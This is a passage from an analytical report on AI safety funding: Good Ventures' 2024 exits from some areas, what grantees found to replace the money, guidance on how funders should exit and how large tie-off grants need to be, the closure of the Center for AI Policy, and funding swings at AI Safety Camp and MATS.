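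Five percent was still a lot of money for small fields. Based on Open Philanthropy's 2022 total, it would be about $32 million a year, nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its existence.

Good Ventures said it had grown too quickly. Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to focus on fewer strategies that they believed in more strongly. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It acknowledged that it was probably leaving good opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

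Moskovitz explained his reasons more fully in online replies to critics. For the couple, each area involved "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as well as money, and he considered these scarcer. He had long considered whether to fund work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, remained unconvinced, and preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over. He also felt responsible for whatever the money supported, even when someone else had chosen the grants.

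Some critics thought lack of time was a euphemism for not believing in the work. Moskovitz replied that all of the work was probably valuable, but later said the cuts had focused on areas of "low conviction + highest pain potential". Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone lost support, argued that the policy was more a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. Moskovitz answered that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" because it was impossible to know every grantee.

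On either reading, the exits support the third premise of the fragility argument, that a funder may leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The support is imperfect because low conviction is a weak judgment about the work. But a grantee studying shrimp could hardly have protected its funding by doing better research.

The exits also change how to interpret Coefficient's figure that over 99.5% of the grants its staff conditionally approve are funded. The figure can stay high even when donors have firm limits, because staff who know the limits stop proposing grants outside them. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said at the time that program staff would now face more constraints on what they could fund. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

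Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas. Grantees and observers worked out that they included farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects, and wild animals. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Moskovitz was reluctant to explain particular decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". Saying little may have spared the donors some arguments, but it made the funding gaps harder for other donors to find. Months later, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* publicly asked grantees to come forward so that donors could learn what needed money.

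Good Ventures partly reversed course. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, and a few smaller areas. For now, it would judge the policy work and the smaller areas case by case. The announcement did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. Open Philanthropy didn't consider the change big, because it was already working more with other donors.

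The reversal came more than 15 months after the exits. A group that received a one-year tie-off grant in June 2024 and closed its digital minds program when the money ran out would have closed it about three months before the reversal.

### What the grantees managed to replace

Several grantees answered that public question in late 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had used Good Ventures money for much of its recent work on shrimp and farmed insects. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps producers stun shrimp before slaughter, received 80–90% of its funding on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

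| Work that lost support | Replacement money reported in late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities: insect welfare | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities: other invertebrates and wild animals | Nothing secure |
| Rethink Priorities: digital minds | Some money, but no long-term commitment |
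| Scientists studying insect welfare, through the new Arthropoda Foundation | Part of what they lost |
| Leaf, which works with high-school students | No new funder |

Leaf's case is slightly different because it lost money when Open Philanthropy stopped funding community-building for high-school students and other minors. Rethink's representative was unsure how much funding for digital minds work Rethink had lost because of the exits.

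The funder's exit was unusually comfortable for the Shrimp Welfare Project, given how dependent the group was. Its grant ran until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement, and the group found replacement funding well before that grant ended. The new funding covered its overhead and a few stunning machines for roughly one more year.

The three replacement commitments with a stated end date all came from the Navigation Fund, another foundation. Its money rescued those groups' work but left them relying on a single new funder whose commitments all end in December 2026. The Shrimp Welfare Project said it wanted more funders for this reason. Grantees that the Navigation Fund didn't support reported partial, short-term or no replacement.

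Good Ventures had hoped that its exits would diversify the funding base. Open Philanthropy put more effort into finding other donors, who by its own account provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. But the main project it described was a $104 million fund to fight lead poisoning, so money from new donors doesn't necessarily replace what the old donor withdrew.

### The handover to Kairos

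Open Philanthropy used to fund university AI safety groups directly, but it has since closed that program and handed funding for most of the groups to Kairos, an organization that trains and supports people entering the field. Open Philanthropy said its view of the groups' value hadn't changed, but that it generally wanted to move its small-grant programs elsewhere and had previously lacked a good candidate to take over this one. It thought student organizers benefited from more active support than it could offer, and that Kairos had the team and record to provide it.

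In 2026, Coefficient handed over its career-change grants to BlueDot. It had already passed funding for university effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A student group in this position has to learn a new application process and win over new staff, but it doesn't have to find a donor who cares about student groups. As with a regrantor, how much safer the group becomes depends on where the new funder gets its money. Since this applied only to "most" groups, some needed another arrangement.

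### What the guidance asks for

Advice to departing funders is fairly consistent. They should tell grantees early, explain why they are leaving, make a final grant, introduce grantees to other funders, and help those that can't continue either merge or close.

*When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) recommends reducing support over at least a year where possible. The MacArthur Foundation, a large US foundation, typically gives about a year's notice when a time-limited grant program ends, and may spread a larger exit over two to three years. One funder told Kibbe that giving notice four months into the second year of a two-year project could be early enough, but that a long-term grantee with a lot of funding needed more notice.

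Bell and colleagues warn that telling grantees about a withdrawal too soon can cause unnecessary stress, while waiting makes it harder for them to plan. Staff may also leave an organization before the funding ends if it announces that it is losing its main funder. Still, a funder that stays silent decides for the grantee what its staff will hear, and the grantee can usually judge that better.

Funders should explain their exits directly. Candid's *Communicating Clearly With Grantees* says that grantees want to know why the money is ending, when, and whether they can hope for more. An honest reason also helps grantees with other funders, who may otherwise assume that they did something wrong. Good Ventures' statement about the value of the work helped in this way, although grantees could quote it only by revealing that they had been dropped.

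The last grant should be flexible, so that the grantee can spend it on fundraising, severance pay or whatever else the transition requires. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation's *210 Goodbyes* (2018) recommends general operating support where practical, and reporting deadlines that fit the grantee's financial year. Funders and grantees agree that general support is the hardest kind of money to replace. A generous last grant can therefore postpone a funding shortfall without preventing it if the grantee uses the money only to carry on as before.

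Departing funders should warn other funders too. The Center for Effective Philanthropy notes that a grantee may have used the departing donor's money to qualify for matching funds, so it can lose two grants when one funder leaves. The Center suggests that the matching funder allow a grace period. This could matter in AI safety, where SFF makes a good part of some awards depend on money from other donors.

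Introductions to other donors may achieve less than funders hope. In Kibbe's interviews, one funder said its central role had made it harder to attract others, who saw the field as already taken care of. AI safety donors could easily assume the same about any group that Coefficient supports.

When a grantee can't replace the money, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Making a Graceful Exit* suggests that the funder pay for individual advice on restructuring or negotiating a merger. A funder can also let a grantee use the rest of a restricted grant to move the project to another host.

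Whether funders follow this advice is less clear. For *Foundation Exits*, Behrens and Gordillo (2019) surveyed members of a US association of foundations and nonprofits, and the two groups gave very different accounts.

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer on length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
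| The foundation helped strengthen grantees' capacity | 64% | 6% |
| Grantees contributed to the exit plan | Almost 90% of those with a plan | None |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |

Only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey, and Behrens and Gordillo couldn't match foundations with their own grantees. Foundations that plan their exits carefully and nonprofits with a grievance may both have been more willing to respond. The differences between the two groups' answers are too large to ignore, but the groups may have described different exits, so the differences don't prove that either was wrong.

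Most of the nonprofits denied that they had depended on the foundation, yet nearly 80% said its exit had harmed their work, and over 60% cut or ended programs. Organizations may therefore be too optimistic when they judge whether they could manage without a funder. One interviewed nonprofit had received grants for eight or nine years and then got less than three months' notice of the exit. Its representative thought the fallout had probably cost more than the grant was worth.

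Little research has tested whether the recommended practices help grantees survive. The Bechtel foundation, which planned to spend most of its money and close, commissioned the survey and employed Kibbe. Its interest in good exits was probably sincere, but funders who care less about exits are likely to handle them worse than the funders in this literature.

### How much notice and money is enough

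A minimum standard follows from the purpose of a tie-off grant. The grantee should have enough funded time to find new money:

funded months left when it hears + months the tie-off covers ≥ months needed to find new money

Advance notice of a funder's exit helps a grantee only while the existing grant is still paying out. After that, reserves can cover some of the shortfall, but a funder shouldn't assume that a grantee has any.

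According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, replacing lost funds or restructuring often takes two years or more. Apart's co-founder gave a similar figure for donors outside AI safety. Within the field, a group that narrowly missed SFF's yearly deadline might wait 16 months.

Suppose a funder pays $56,000 of a group's $80,000 monthly budget. The table shows how large a tie-off grant the funder would have to give to cover its share while the group searches for new funding.

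| Funded months left at notice | Tie-off for a 16-month search | Tie-off for a 24-month search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $896,000 | $1,344,000 |
| 6 | $560,000 | $1,008,000 |
| 12 | $224,000 | $672,000 |
| 18 | $0 | $336,000 |

Telling grantees early is the cheapest part of a good exit. Each extra month of notice saves the funder $56,000, because the grantee can look for replacement funding while it is still spending money the funder has already committed.

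A one-year tie-off, like the one for the Center for AI Safety, covers a 16-month search only if the grantee learns of the exit at least four months before its existing grant ends. The center survived, and SFF recommended money for both it and its advocacy arm in 2025. The Shrimp Welfare Project's 18 months met the shorter standard without a tie-off.

The formula needs adjustment. A search can fail, so the grantee should also have money for final salaries and other closing costs. A funder that supplies 5% of a budget can reasonably give much less, since the grantee could probably absorb the loss. A funder that has already persuaded someone else to take over may need to cover only the gap before the new grant begins.

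A funder could also spread the same amount over a longer period. With $672,000, the funder in the example could pay its full share for one year, or three quarters of it in the first year and one quarter in the second. The longer version gives the group two years to replace all of the funder's share but requires it to raise or save $168,000 in the first. It works better for a group that can steadily add small donors than for one waiting for a single large grant.

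### Two exits from other fields

Open Philanthropy and the MacArthur Foundation have both left large programs with much more generous terms than most AI safety groups could expect.

Open Philanthropy had given more than $130 million over six years to US criminal justice reform. In November 2021 it turned the program into an independent fund called Just Impact, run by the same staff. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) praised the team's work but wrote that money could do more good in poorer countries, for example by paying for mosquito nets.

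The MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear security since the 1980s. At the end of 2020, after a strategy review, it decided to leave the field earlier than planned. An evaluation had found no clear path from its grants to the results it wanted within the program's time frame. The foundation told grantees in February 2021 and then provided a final three-year round of funding, which it called a capstone.

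| | Open Philanthropy, criminal justice | MacArthur, nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier giving | Over $130M in six years | Just over $100M in 2015–2020 |
| Final funding | About $50M over 3.5 years | About $30M over three years |
| Yearly average, before and after | $22M, then $14M | $17M, then $10M |
| Who distributed the final money | Former staff, in a new fund | MacArthur |

Both funders cut their yearly spending by a little over a third and kept paying at the lower rate for at least three years. Open Philanthropy later recorded its grant as $52 million.

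Just Impact began with a further $39 million from five other donors, according to *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021). If it spent all its starting funds over the same 3.5 years, its yearly budget would have exceeded what Open Philanthropy had been giving each year. But the team had already given or advised on more than $250 million in grants, according to the same article, compared with Open Philanthropy's own $130 million. Other donors had therefore been following the team's advice for years, and some of the $39 million may have replaced what they already gave. Keeping the staff together probably helped keep those donors.

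MacArthur's nuclear grantees had a harder time. The foundation's final grants included $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organizations it considered central to the field. Nearly half of them had found at least some replacement money by mid-2024, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Most still worried that they couldn't continue as before, and a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis.

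MacArthur did not handle its exit carelessly, but grantees still had to adjust. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* quotes Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and was grateful for three years to prepare but still called the withdrawal disruptive. John Tierney, who headed another arms control group, hadn't expected the exit but said that his group's operations were stable and it would adjust.

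MacArthur had been the largest of the few foundations still funding nuclear security. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected its departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new funders such as Longview. Although MacArthur exceeded the two-year minimum, roughly half of its central grantees found no replacement. More time helps a grantee reach other donors, but there may not be enough of them.

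That is a worrying precedent for AI safety, where Coefficient supplies more than half of estimated giving. If it left the field, only the groups that other funders already liked might survive, even with three years' notice. A tie-off is much more likely to work when Coefficient drops a single group or a small area, because the remaining funders have less to replace.

### The case against generous exits

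A funder usually leaves because it thinks it has found something better to support, so a tie-off grant takes money away from that work. At one foundation in Kibbe's study, every unit had to cut its budget by 25% to pay for a transition fund.

Tie-off grants can cost a funder a lot. Suppose a funder thinks its new grantees do twice as much good per dollar as the old one. By its own estimate, a $672,000 tie-off does only as much good as $336,000 spent on the new grantees. If it also followed every three years of support with a one-year tie-off at the full rate, a quarter of its money would go to groups it had decided to stop funding. It might then become more cautious about funding new groups, which would be bad for a field that needs experiments.

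MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, defends exits on similar grounds. He told Inside Philanthropy that without them, the foundation couldn't change with the times or bring in a more diverse set of grantees. A funder that could never leave would mostly serve the organizations that happened to reach it first.

These are good reasons to limit tie-offs, but comparing old and new work leaves out part of a tie-off's value. A trained team is hard to reassemble, and a year's funding may keep it together until another donor takes over. If groups can rely on tie-offs, they can also manage with smaller reserves, since the funder is in effect holding a shared reserve for them.

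The objection is also weaker when the funder is short of something other than money. Good Ventures said it was short of its leaders' time, and a tie-off grant uses little of that. The objection is strongest when the funder has concluded that the work is ineffective or harmful. The funder then has little reason to pay for two more years of it, though the staff still need fair notice and the organization needs enough money to close properly.

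## When a closure reflects a funder's judgment: the Center for AI Policy

Some nonprofits lose their funding because funders looked at their work and decided the money would do more good elsewhere. Such a closure does not support the third premise of the fragility argument, that a funder may leave for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. It may even be good for the field. Most AI safety nonprofits have no customers who could stop buying, so a group doing weak work can continue as long as someone funds it.

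But closures help only if weak groups close much more often than good ones. Suppose a field has 100 groups, 20 of them weak, and funders' decisions lead 80% of the weak groups and 10% of the good ones to close. Then 16 weak groups and 8 good ones would close, so a third of the closures would be mistakes.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in 2025 after nearly every funder it approached turned it down. Its director and a former employee both wrote at length about why, so it is an unusually good case for examining whether a closure reflected funders' judgment of the organization.

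### Two years in Washington

CAIP, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, launched in June 2023 to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and could shut down AI development in an emergency. CAIP told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction.

The Center for AI Policy got its first money from private donors and a grant round called Lightspeed Grants. Even at launch, it described itself as "funding constrained".

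CAIP began with four volunteers with no political experience, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. Much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires. Thomas Larsen, its co-founder and first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe later said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the short time left before superintelligence.

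Raising money was easy at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising the money for a year of that person's salary took only one. By January 2025 CAIP had ten staff.

In under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week. It wrote a full model bill, and three congressional offices accepted its suggested changes to their draft bills. None of those three bills passed, though Congress passed very little that session. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of a bill on screening synthetic DNA orders, which could otherwise help terrorists obtain a bioweapon.

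In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public in May, CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month. Without new money, it would have to close within 30 days.

Green-Lowe denied that this was a planning failure, arguing that a team of ten had seemed modest given the money available in 2024. That is only partly convincing, because donors who say yes after half an hour can also change their minds quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had already refused CAIP a grant in March 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 for CAIP, which would cover just over two months of its full budget.

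Green-Lowe also saw no good way to shrink CAIP. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees, and the lobbyists needed support from policy experts and organizers. When CAIP had tried to do without some of those roles, congressional offices asked whom it represented, and it had no persuasive answer. Still, CAIP had averaged about six full-time staff over its life. By May it was too late for cuts to help much. If costs fell in proportion to staff, going back to six people would have made the cash last about eight weeks instead of five.

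The grants CAIP still hoped for were uncertain or would have come too late. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, would not announce its decision until June. SFF probably wouldn't pay until September or October.

At least one reader gave $10,000, but the appeal failed. Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was closing "due to a lack of funding". In CAIP's last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what their model bill would cost the government and companies. One of them put together a package of internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group.

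### What the funders told CAIP

In the appeal, Green-Lowe named eight institutions and individuals that had turned CAIP down and said that none had shared any specific criticism. But Green-Lowe later published some of the replies, and Open Philanthropy's did contain criticism.

| Funder | Reply to CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Thought well of its policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes"; found its lobbying record better than first thought, but still not strong enough |
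| Longview Philanthropy | Called its work good, but had more promising options in AI policy than its donors could fund |
| LTFF | Sent a standard refusal in 2024 with no reasons |
| Macroscopic | Declined after consulting advisers and gave no reasons |
| SFF | Recommended $288,000 in 2024, although one evaluator preferred other US policy groups |

In its reply, Open Philanthropy gave both a judgment of CAIP and reasons unrelated to CAIP's quality. It said advocacy groups of CAIP's legal type faced an "especially high bar" because they were politically sensitive and their tax treatment made donations scarce. A charity doing equally good work might therefore have received a grant.

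SFF also became more cautious about funding advocacy groups like CAIP. It recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in its 2024 round but only $772,000 in 2025, although the 2025 round was much larger overall. According to Green-Lowe's appeal, SFF had announced a limit on such grants. So CAIP's most consistent institutional backer was becoming less able to support it, however well it performed.

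### Three explanations

In a postmortem, a former member of CAIP's policy team offered three explanations for the loss of funding: CAIP wasn't very effective, funders set the bar for advocacy too high, or the funding system favors research. The writer thought the truth was probably some mixture of these.

There is fairly strong evidence that CAIP had serious internal problems. According to the postmortem, CAIP hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. A reorganization fixed only some of these problems. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. The author wouldn't blame a funder for counting that against CAIP.

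The author came to give this explanation more weight while writing the postmortem. Several people who knew the funders said that CAIP's troubles came mainly from its own shortcomings rather than from opposition to advocacy, though none of them argued that CAIP had done more harm than good. They may have wanted to defend decisions made by people they knew. But the author, as a former employee, had an obvious reason to blame the funders instead, so the change of mind is good evidence for this explanation.

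Funders had two main reasons for setting a high bar for advocacy. A weak group can use up the limited time that congressional staff have for AI safety, and a clumsy one can turn the subject into a partisan fight or help pass a bad law that is hard to repeal. A failed research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. On the worry about staff time, the postmortem argues that interest can spread. Representative Bill Foster, for example, visited a CAIP event where students demonstrated AI risks, and has since attended other AI safety events. One congressman is thin evidence, and the author found the worry about backfiring more persuasive.

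For the third explanation, the postmortem estimates that about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or roughly $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The estimate is very rough. Its 90% range was 1–15%, partly because funders don't always publish political grants. Green-Lowe counted three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and, on the main funders' grantmaking teams, four people with research backgrounds for every one with advocacy experience.

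Those ratios might explain why advocacy as a whole got little money, but not why CAIP closed when other advocacy groups didn't. A low share doesn't prove bias either, since funders may have had good reasons to prefer research.

Much more money for political work appeared later. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports on a 501(c)(4) with several political action committees that spend money on elections. The group had raised $20 million of that total in the previous ten days, and an earlier $20 million had come from the AI company Anthropic. Two percent of the $80 million would have funded CAIP for a year. CAIP might not have received any of it, because election spending attracts different donors than meetings with congressional staff do. But the timing suggests that money for advocacy was unusually scarce in 2025, and a group with a year's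 reserve could have stayed open long enough to seek some of the later funding.

Green-Lowe mostly blamed how funders make decisions. Green-Lowe thought Larsen's departure counted for far too much because funders had no formal criteria to weigh it against. Green-Lowe had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn, and wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scoring criteria.

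One grantmaker objected that advocates would then chase the points, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with unimportant staff. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too. An LTFF manager made the more basic point that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate in this field that grantmakers mostly have to make their best guess.

At least one major donor tried to estimate how much good a group's preferred laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's bill was less likely to pass than others but would do far more good if passed. If it had a 0.1% chance and a more modest bill had a 10% chance, CAIP's would need to do 100 times as much good to be equally promising. Nobody can estimate the bills' chances or benefits precisely enough to settle that comparison with a scoring sheet.

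### Telling sound judgment from fragility

An outsider can look for four signs that a closure reflects sound judgment: several funders reached the same view independently, they gave reasons, other people could see how the group performed, and similar groups survived.

Eight refusals are weaker evidence against CAIP than they may seem, because funders refuse most applicants. The LTFF accepted only 19.3% of applications in the 11 months to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*) and 37.4% in the 16 months before that (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). If eight funders decided independently, an average applicant would have about a 2% chance of being refused by all of them at the earlier acceptance rate and an 18% chance at the later one. CAIP was asking for much more than a typical LTFF grant, so its chance of eight refusals may have been higher.

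The eight probably didn't form their opinions independently. Some told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money, and one SFF evaluator mainly deferred to people in Washington. If several funders asked the same few people, their refusals may reflect little more than one opinion. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the eight, had also been an SFF evaluator in the 2024 round that backed CAIP.

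But some of the doubts came from people with direct knowledge. An LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted.

The early decisions to fund CAIP may have been no more independent of each other than the later refusals were. Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed Grants and SFF's own round in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Grants from both could therefore reflect one donor's willingness to take a chance, although different evaluators advised on each round.

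Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seem to have considered CAIP worth funding in 2024, but not urgent. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) shows where more money would have gone if other donors had supplied it. With another $10 million, CAIP would have received $90,000 more, an increase of 31%, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $290,000 more, an increase of 18%. With only $5 million more, CAIP would have received no additional money, or too little for SFF to list, while the Action Fund would have received an additional $140,000.

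The reasons funders gave are too vague to check. Open Philanthropy didn't explain what better political skills would have looked like, and Longview didn't name the better options. The judgments may still have been right, since funders have reasons to be vague. Publishing harsh criticism can ruin a group's chances elsewhere, and people who criticize a group in private often want to stay anonymous. One reader of the appeal argued that small donors should be wary of any group that all the major funders have rejected, since those funders usually know more. That is sensible advice for each donor, but if everyone follows it, a mistake by the first few funders will never be corrected. Green-Lowe said that if CAIP had been given a specific criticism, it would probably have accepted it and agreed that the money was better spent elsewhere.

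Outsiders couldn't see how much CAIP achieved. They could count its meetings, events and articles, but they couldn't check which offices had accepted its changes to their bills, because naming those offices would have broken Washington's norms. Two people who worked in related areas publicly praised the team, but one had collaborated with CAIP. According to the postmortem, even the staff didn't really know what difference they had made. CAIP was trying to build relationships that would matter after a future AI disaster, and a group with that aim can look the same whether it is succeeding or failing.

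The survival of similar groups counts against CAIP. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund carried on, and Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so funders were willing to pay for some advocacy. The comparison is imperfect, because these groups mostly asked for more moderate laws or had other large backers. CAIP may have been a weak organization, but according to the postmortem, no other known advocacy group was still developing a bill as ambitious as CAIP's after it closed.

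CAIP's internal problems make it likely that the funders' judgment was at least partly sound. It is unclear how much weaker CAIP was than the groups the funders chose instead, or whether they would have refused a charity with the same strengths and faults. Because CAIP had a short runway, it closed before either question was answered.

A successor could provide better evidence about why CAIP closed. If funders supported a more experienced team with the same agenda, CAIP's own failings would look like the main cause. If they refused a well-run successor too, the high bar for advocacy would be the more likely explanation. According to the postmortem, several people said they would be excited to see a successor.

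## Growth and contraction in training and fellowship programs

Training programs are a good test of the fragility argument's fourth premise, that an organization can't shrink to what it can afford and recover later. A program can run a smaller class or skip one without closing.

### Why training programs swing so widely

A research group employs mostly the same people from year to year, so a large budget cut means laying some of them off. Most training programs run in cohorts and have usually promised nothing to the next trainees when one cohort ends, so a director can halve or cancel the next class without much disruption.

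Training programs also supply people for the field's growth, which varies much more than its size. Suppose AI safety organizations employ 500 people and lose 50 a year. To grow by 20%, they need 150 new people that year. If headcount instead stays flat, they need only 50 to replace those who leave, which is two thirds fewer.

Training results arrive too late to help a funder decide on the next cohort. Timaeus, a research group founded by MATS alumni, got its first $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organization that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund picked this example to raise money, so it is hardly typical. But a funder deciding in 2023 whether to pay for more MATS scholars couldn't have known about even this success.

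Few funders pay for this kind of work, and their evaluations aren't always independent. In one round, the same person evaluated AI Safety Camp for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), so one skeptical evaluator could cost the camp two grants.

### The cycle since 2022

The table follows two programs and the LTFF through the cycle. The LTFF's payouts for 2024 and 2025 are Manifund's estimates.

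| | AI Safety Camp | MATS | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 229 applications | Early cohorts of about 30 | Growing |
| 2023 | Froze staff salaries | Growing toward 60 per cohort | Lost its guaranteed money from Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | 26 projects, with unpaid organizers | 60 in the winter cohort | $5–6M |
| 2025 | 32 projects | 100 fellows, twice a year | $1.2M |
| 2026 | 27 projects | Planned 120 fellows twice, plus an autumn cohort | Closed in August |

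The programs recovered unevenly because their funders did. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025, while the LTFF's payouts fell by about 80%. MATS relied mainly on Coefficient, while AI Safety Camp had relied on the LTFF and SFF.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program that runs for about three months. Small teams each work on a project proposed by a research lead. The camp needs no building and very few staff, so it should be easy to shrink.

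AI Safety Camp's income has been irregular. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organizers, describes running the third and fourth editions on very little money before the camp received $120,000 in 2021, $85,000 of it from the Long-Term Future Fund (Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*).

The collapse of FTX ended that good period. Some of the camp's grants had come from FTX money, so the camp froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded repayment. Open Philanthropy declined its request to cover the frozen money. In June 2023 the camp froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. It still had $99,000 from SFF, but that was earmarked for participants' stipends. Ellen and Linda Linsefors, the camp's other organizer, ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

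That edition had 130 participants. While it was under way, AI Safety Camp told donors that the organizers no longer had the savings to work unpaid and wouldn't run a tenth edition without funding. It had $7,000 in pledges on Manifund and would have to return them unless pledges reached $28,000.

The organizers had costed two versions of the tenth edition:

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
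| Organizers | 2, for 4 months | 3, for 6 months |
| Organizers' salaries | $56,000 | $126,000 |
| Participants' stipends | $0 | $185,000 |
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

In the budget version, organizers would help projects start but not support teams afterward, and they would have no time to evaluate the program. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the camp eventually raised $65,500 there. According to Ellen, it received another $7,500 from private donors and $30,000 in early speculation grants from SFF, but nothing from SFF's main round.

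SFF said it was overwhelmed by about 100 projects, and that funding had become scarcer after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, a network that grew up around forums such as LessWrong. A group could suffer when a funder it had never relied on stopped giving, as had also happened after FTX collapsed.

For the eleventh edition, the organizers published what they would do with different amounts:

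| Raised | What the camp would run |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 projects, but no full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 projects, with two organizers |
| $70,000 | 35 projects, with a third organizer |
| $300,000 | 40 projects, with stipends |

AI Safety Camp raised $45,115 on Manifund and ran 27 projects from January to April 2026, according to Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. That was five fewer projects than the year before, although the tenth edition had drawn 405 applications, a 65% increase by the camp's count.

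SFF's support then grew sharply. AI Safety Camp advertised that SFF would match up to $110,000 of outside donations, probably as part of the $200,000 that SFF recommended for it in 2025. By the time of a later appeal, $50,000 of the match was left, so other donors had presumably given about $60,000. The camp wanted $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its twelfth edition and up to $54,000 more for runway and another organizer. It is still operating, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists its latest application window as November 13 to 29, 2026.

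The contraction may partly have reflected a sound judgment of the camp. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated it for the LTFF, felt "unexcited about almost all the research directions" and thought the research leads were markedly worse than in earlier years. Habryka had considered funding only the good teams, but there were too few. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, and that Habryka had stopped recommending the camp at the same time as money for AI safety dropped.

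Both explanations are plausible, because a funder with less money has to turn down programs it once thought good enough. The camp was also easy to criticize because it accepted any project that met a minimum standard. It has since become more selective. In Linsefors's half of the ninth edition, the organizers rejected about a fifth of proposals. For the eleventh, the organizer of the research projects accepted 19 of 31.

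Some evidence suggests that the camp is good value. Arb Research, a consultancy the camp commissioned, made a preliminary estimate that it produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. A critic objected that counting researchers ignores how much the value of their work varies. Several alumni went on to work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, but it is hard to know how many would have entered the field without the camp.

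### MATS

MATS had a large and fairly steady funder, Open Philanthropy, over the same years. These are the grants with known amounts, taken from the data site Extruct and Open Philanthropy's own pages.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | $1.0M | An early cohort |
| November 2022 | $1.5M | Third cohort |
| 2023 | $1.2M, plus a separate grant | Fourth cohort |
| May 2024 | $2.4M | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
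| June 2024 | $3.4M | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| 2025 | $2.3M | Research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort |

Open Philanthropy's May 2024 grants went to the charity through which it had earlier funded MATS (*AI Safety Support*, 2024), and its June grants went to MATS itself (*MATS Research*, 2024). If none of this money is counted twice, it comes to about $2.9 million per cohort, nearly double what Open Philanthropy gave for the third cohort.

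MATS Research expected to have less money than it wanted for its summer 2024 program, and looked for other donors to fund additional scholars. It had already raised enough on Manifund to add 8.5 scholars to the previous winter's cohort, at $22,400 each. Limited funding slowed MATS's growth, whereas a shortage at AI Safety Camp left people working without pay.

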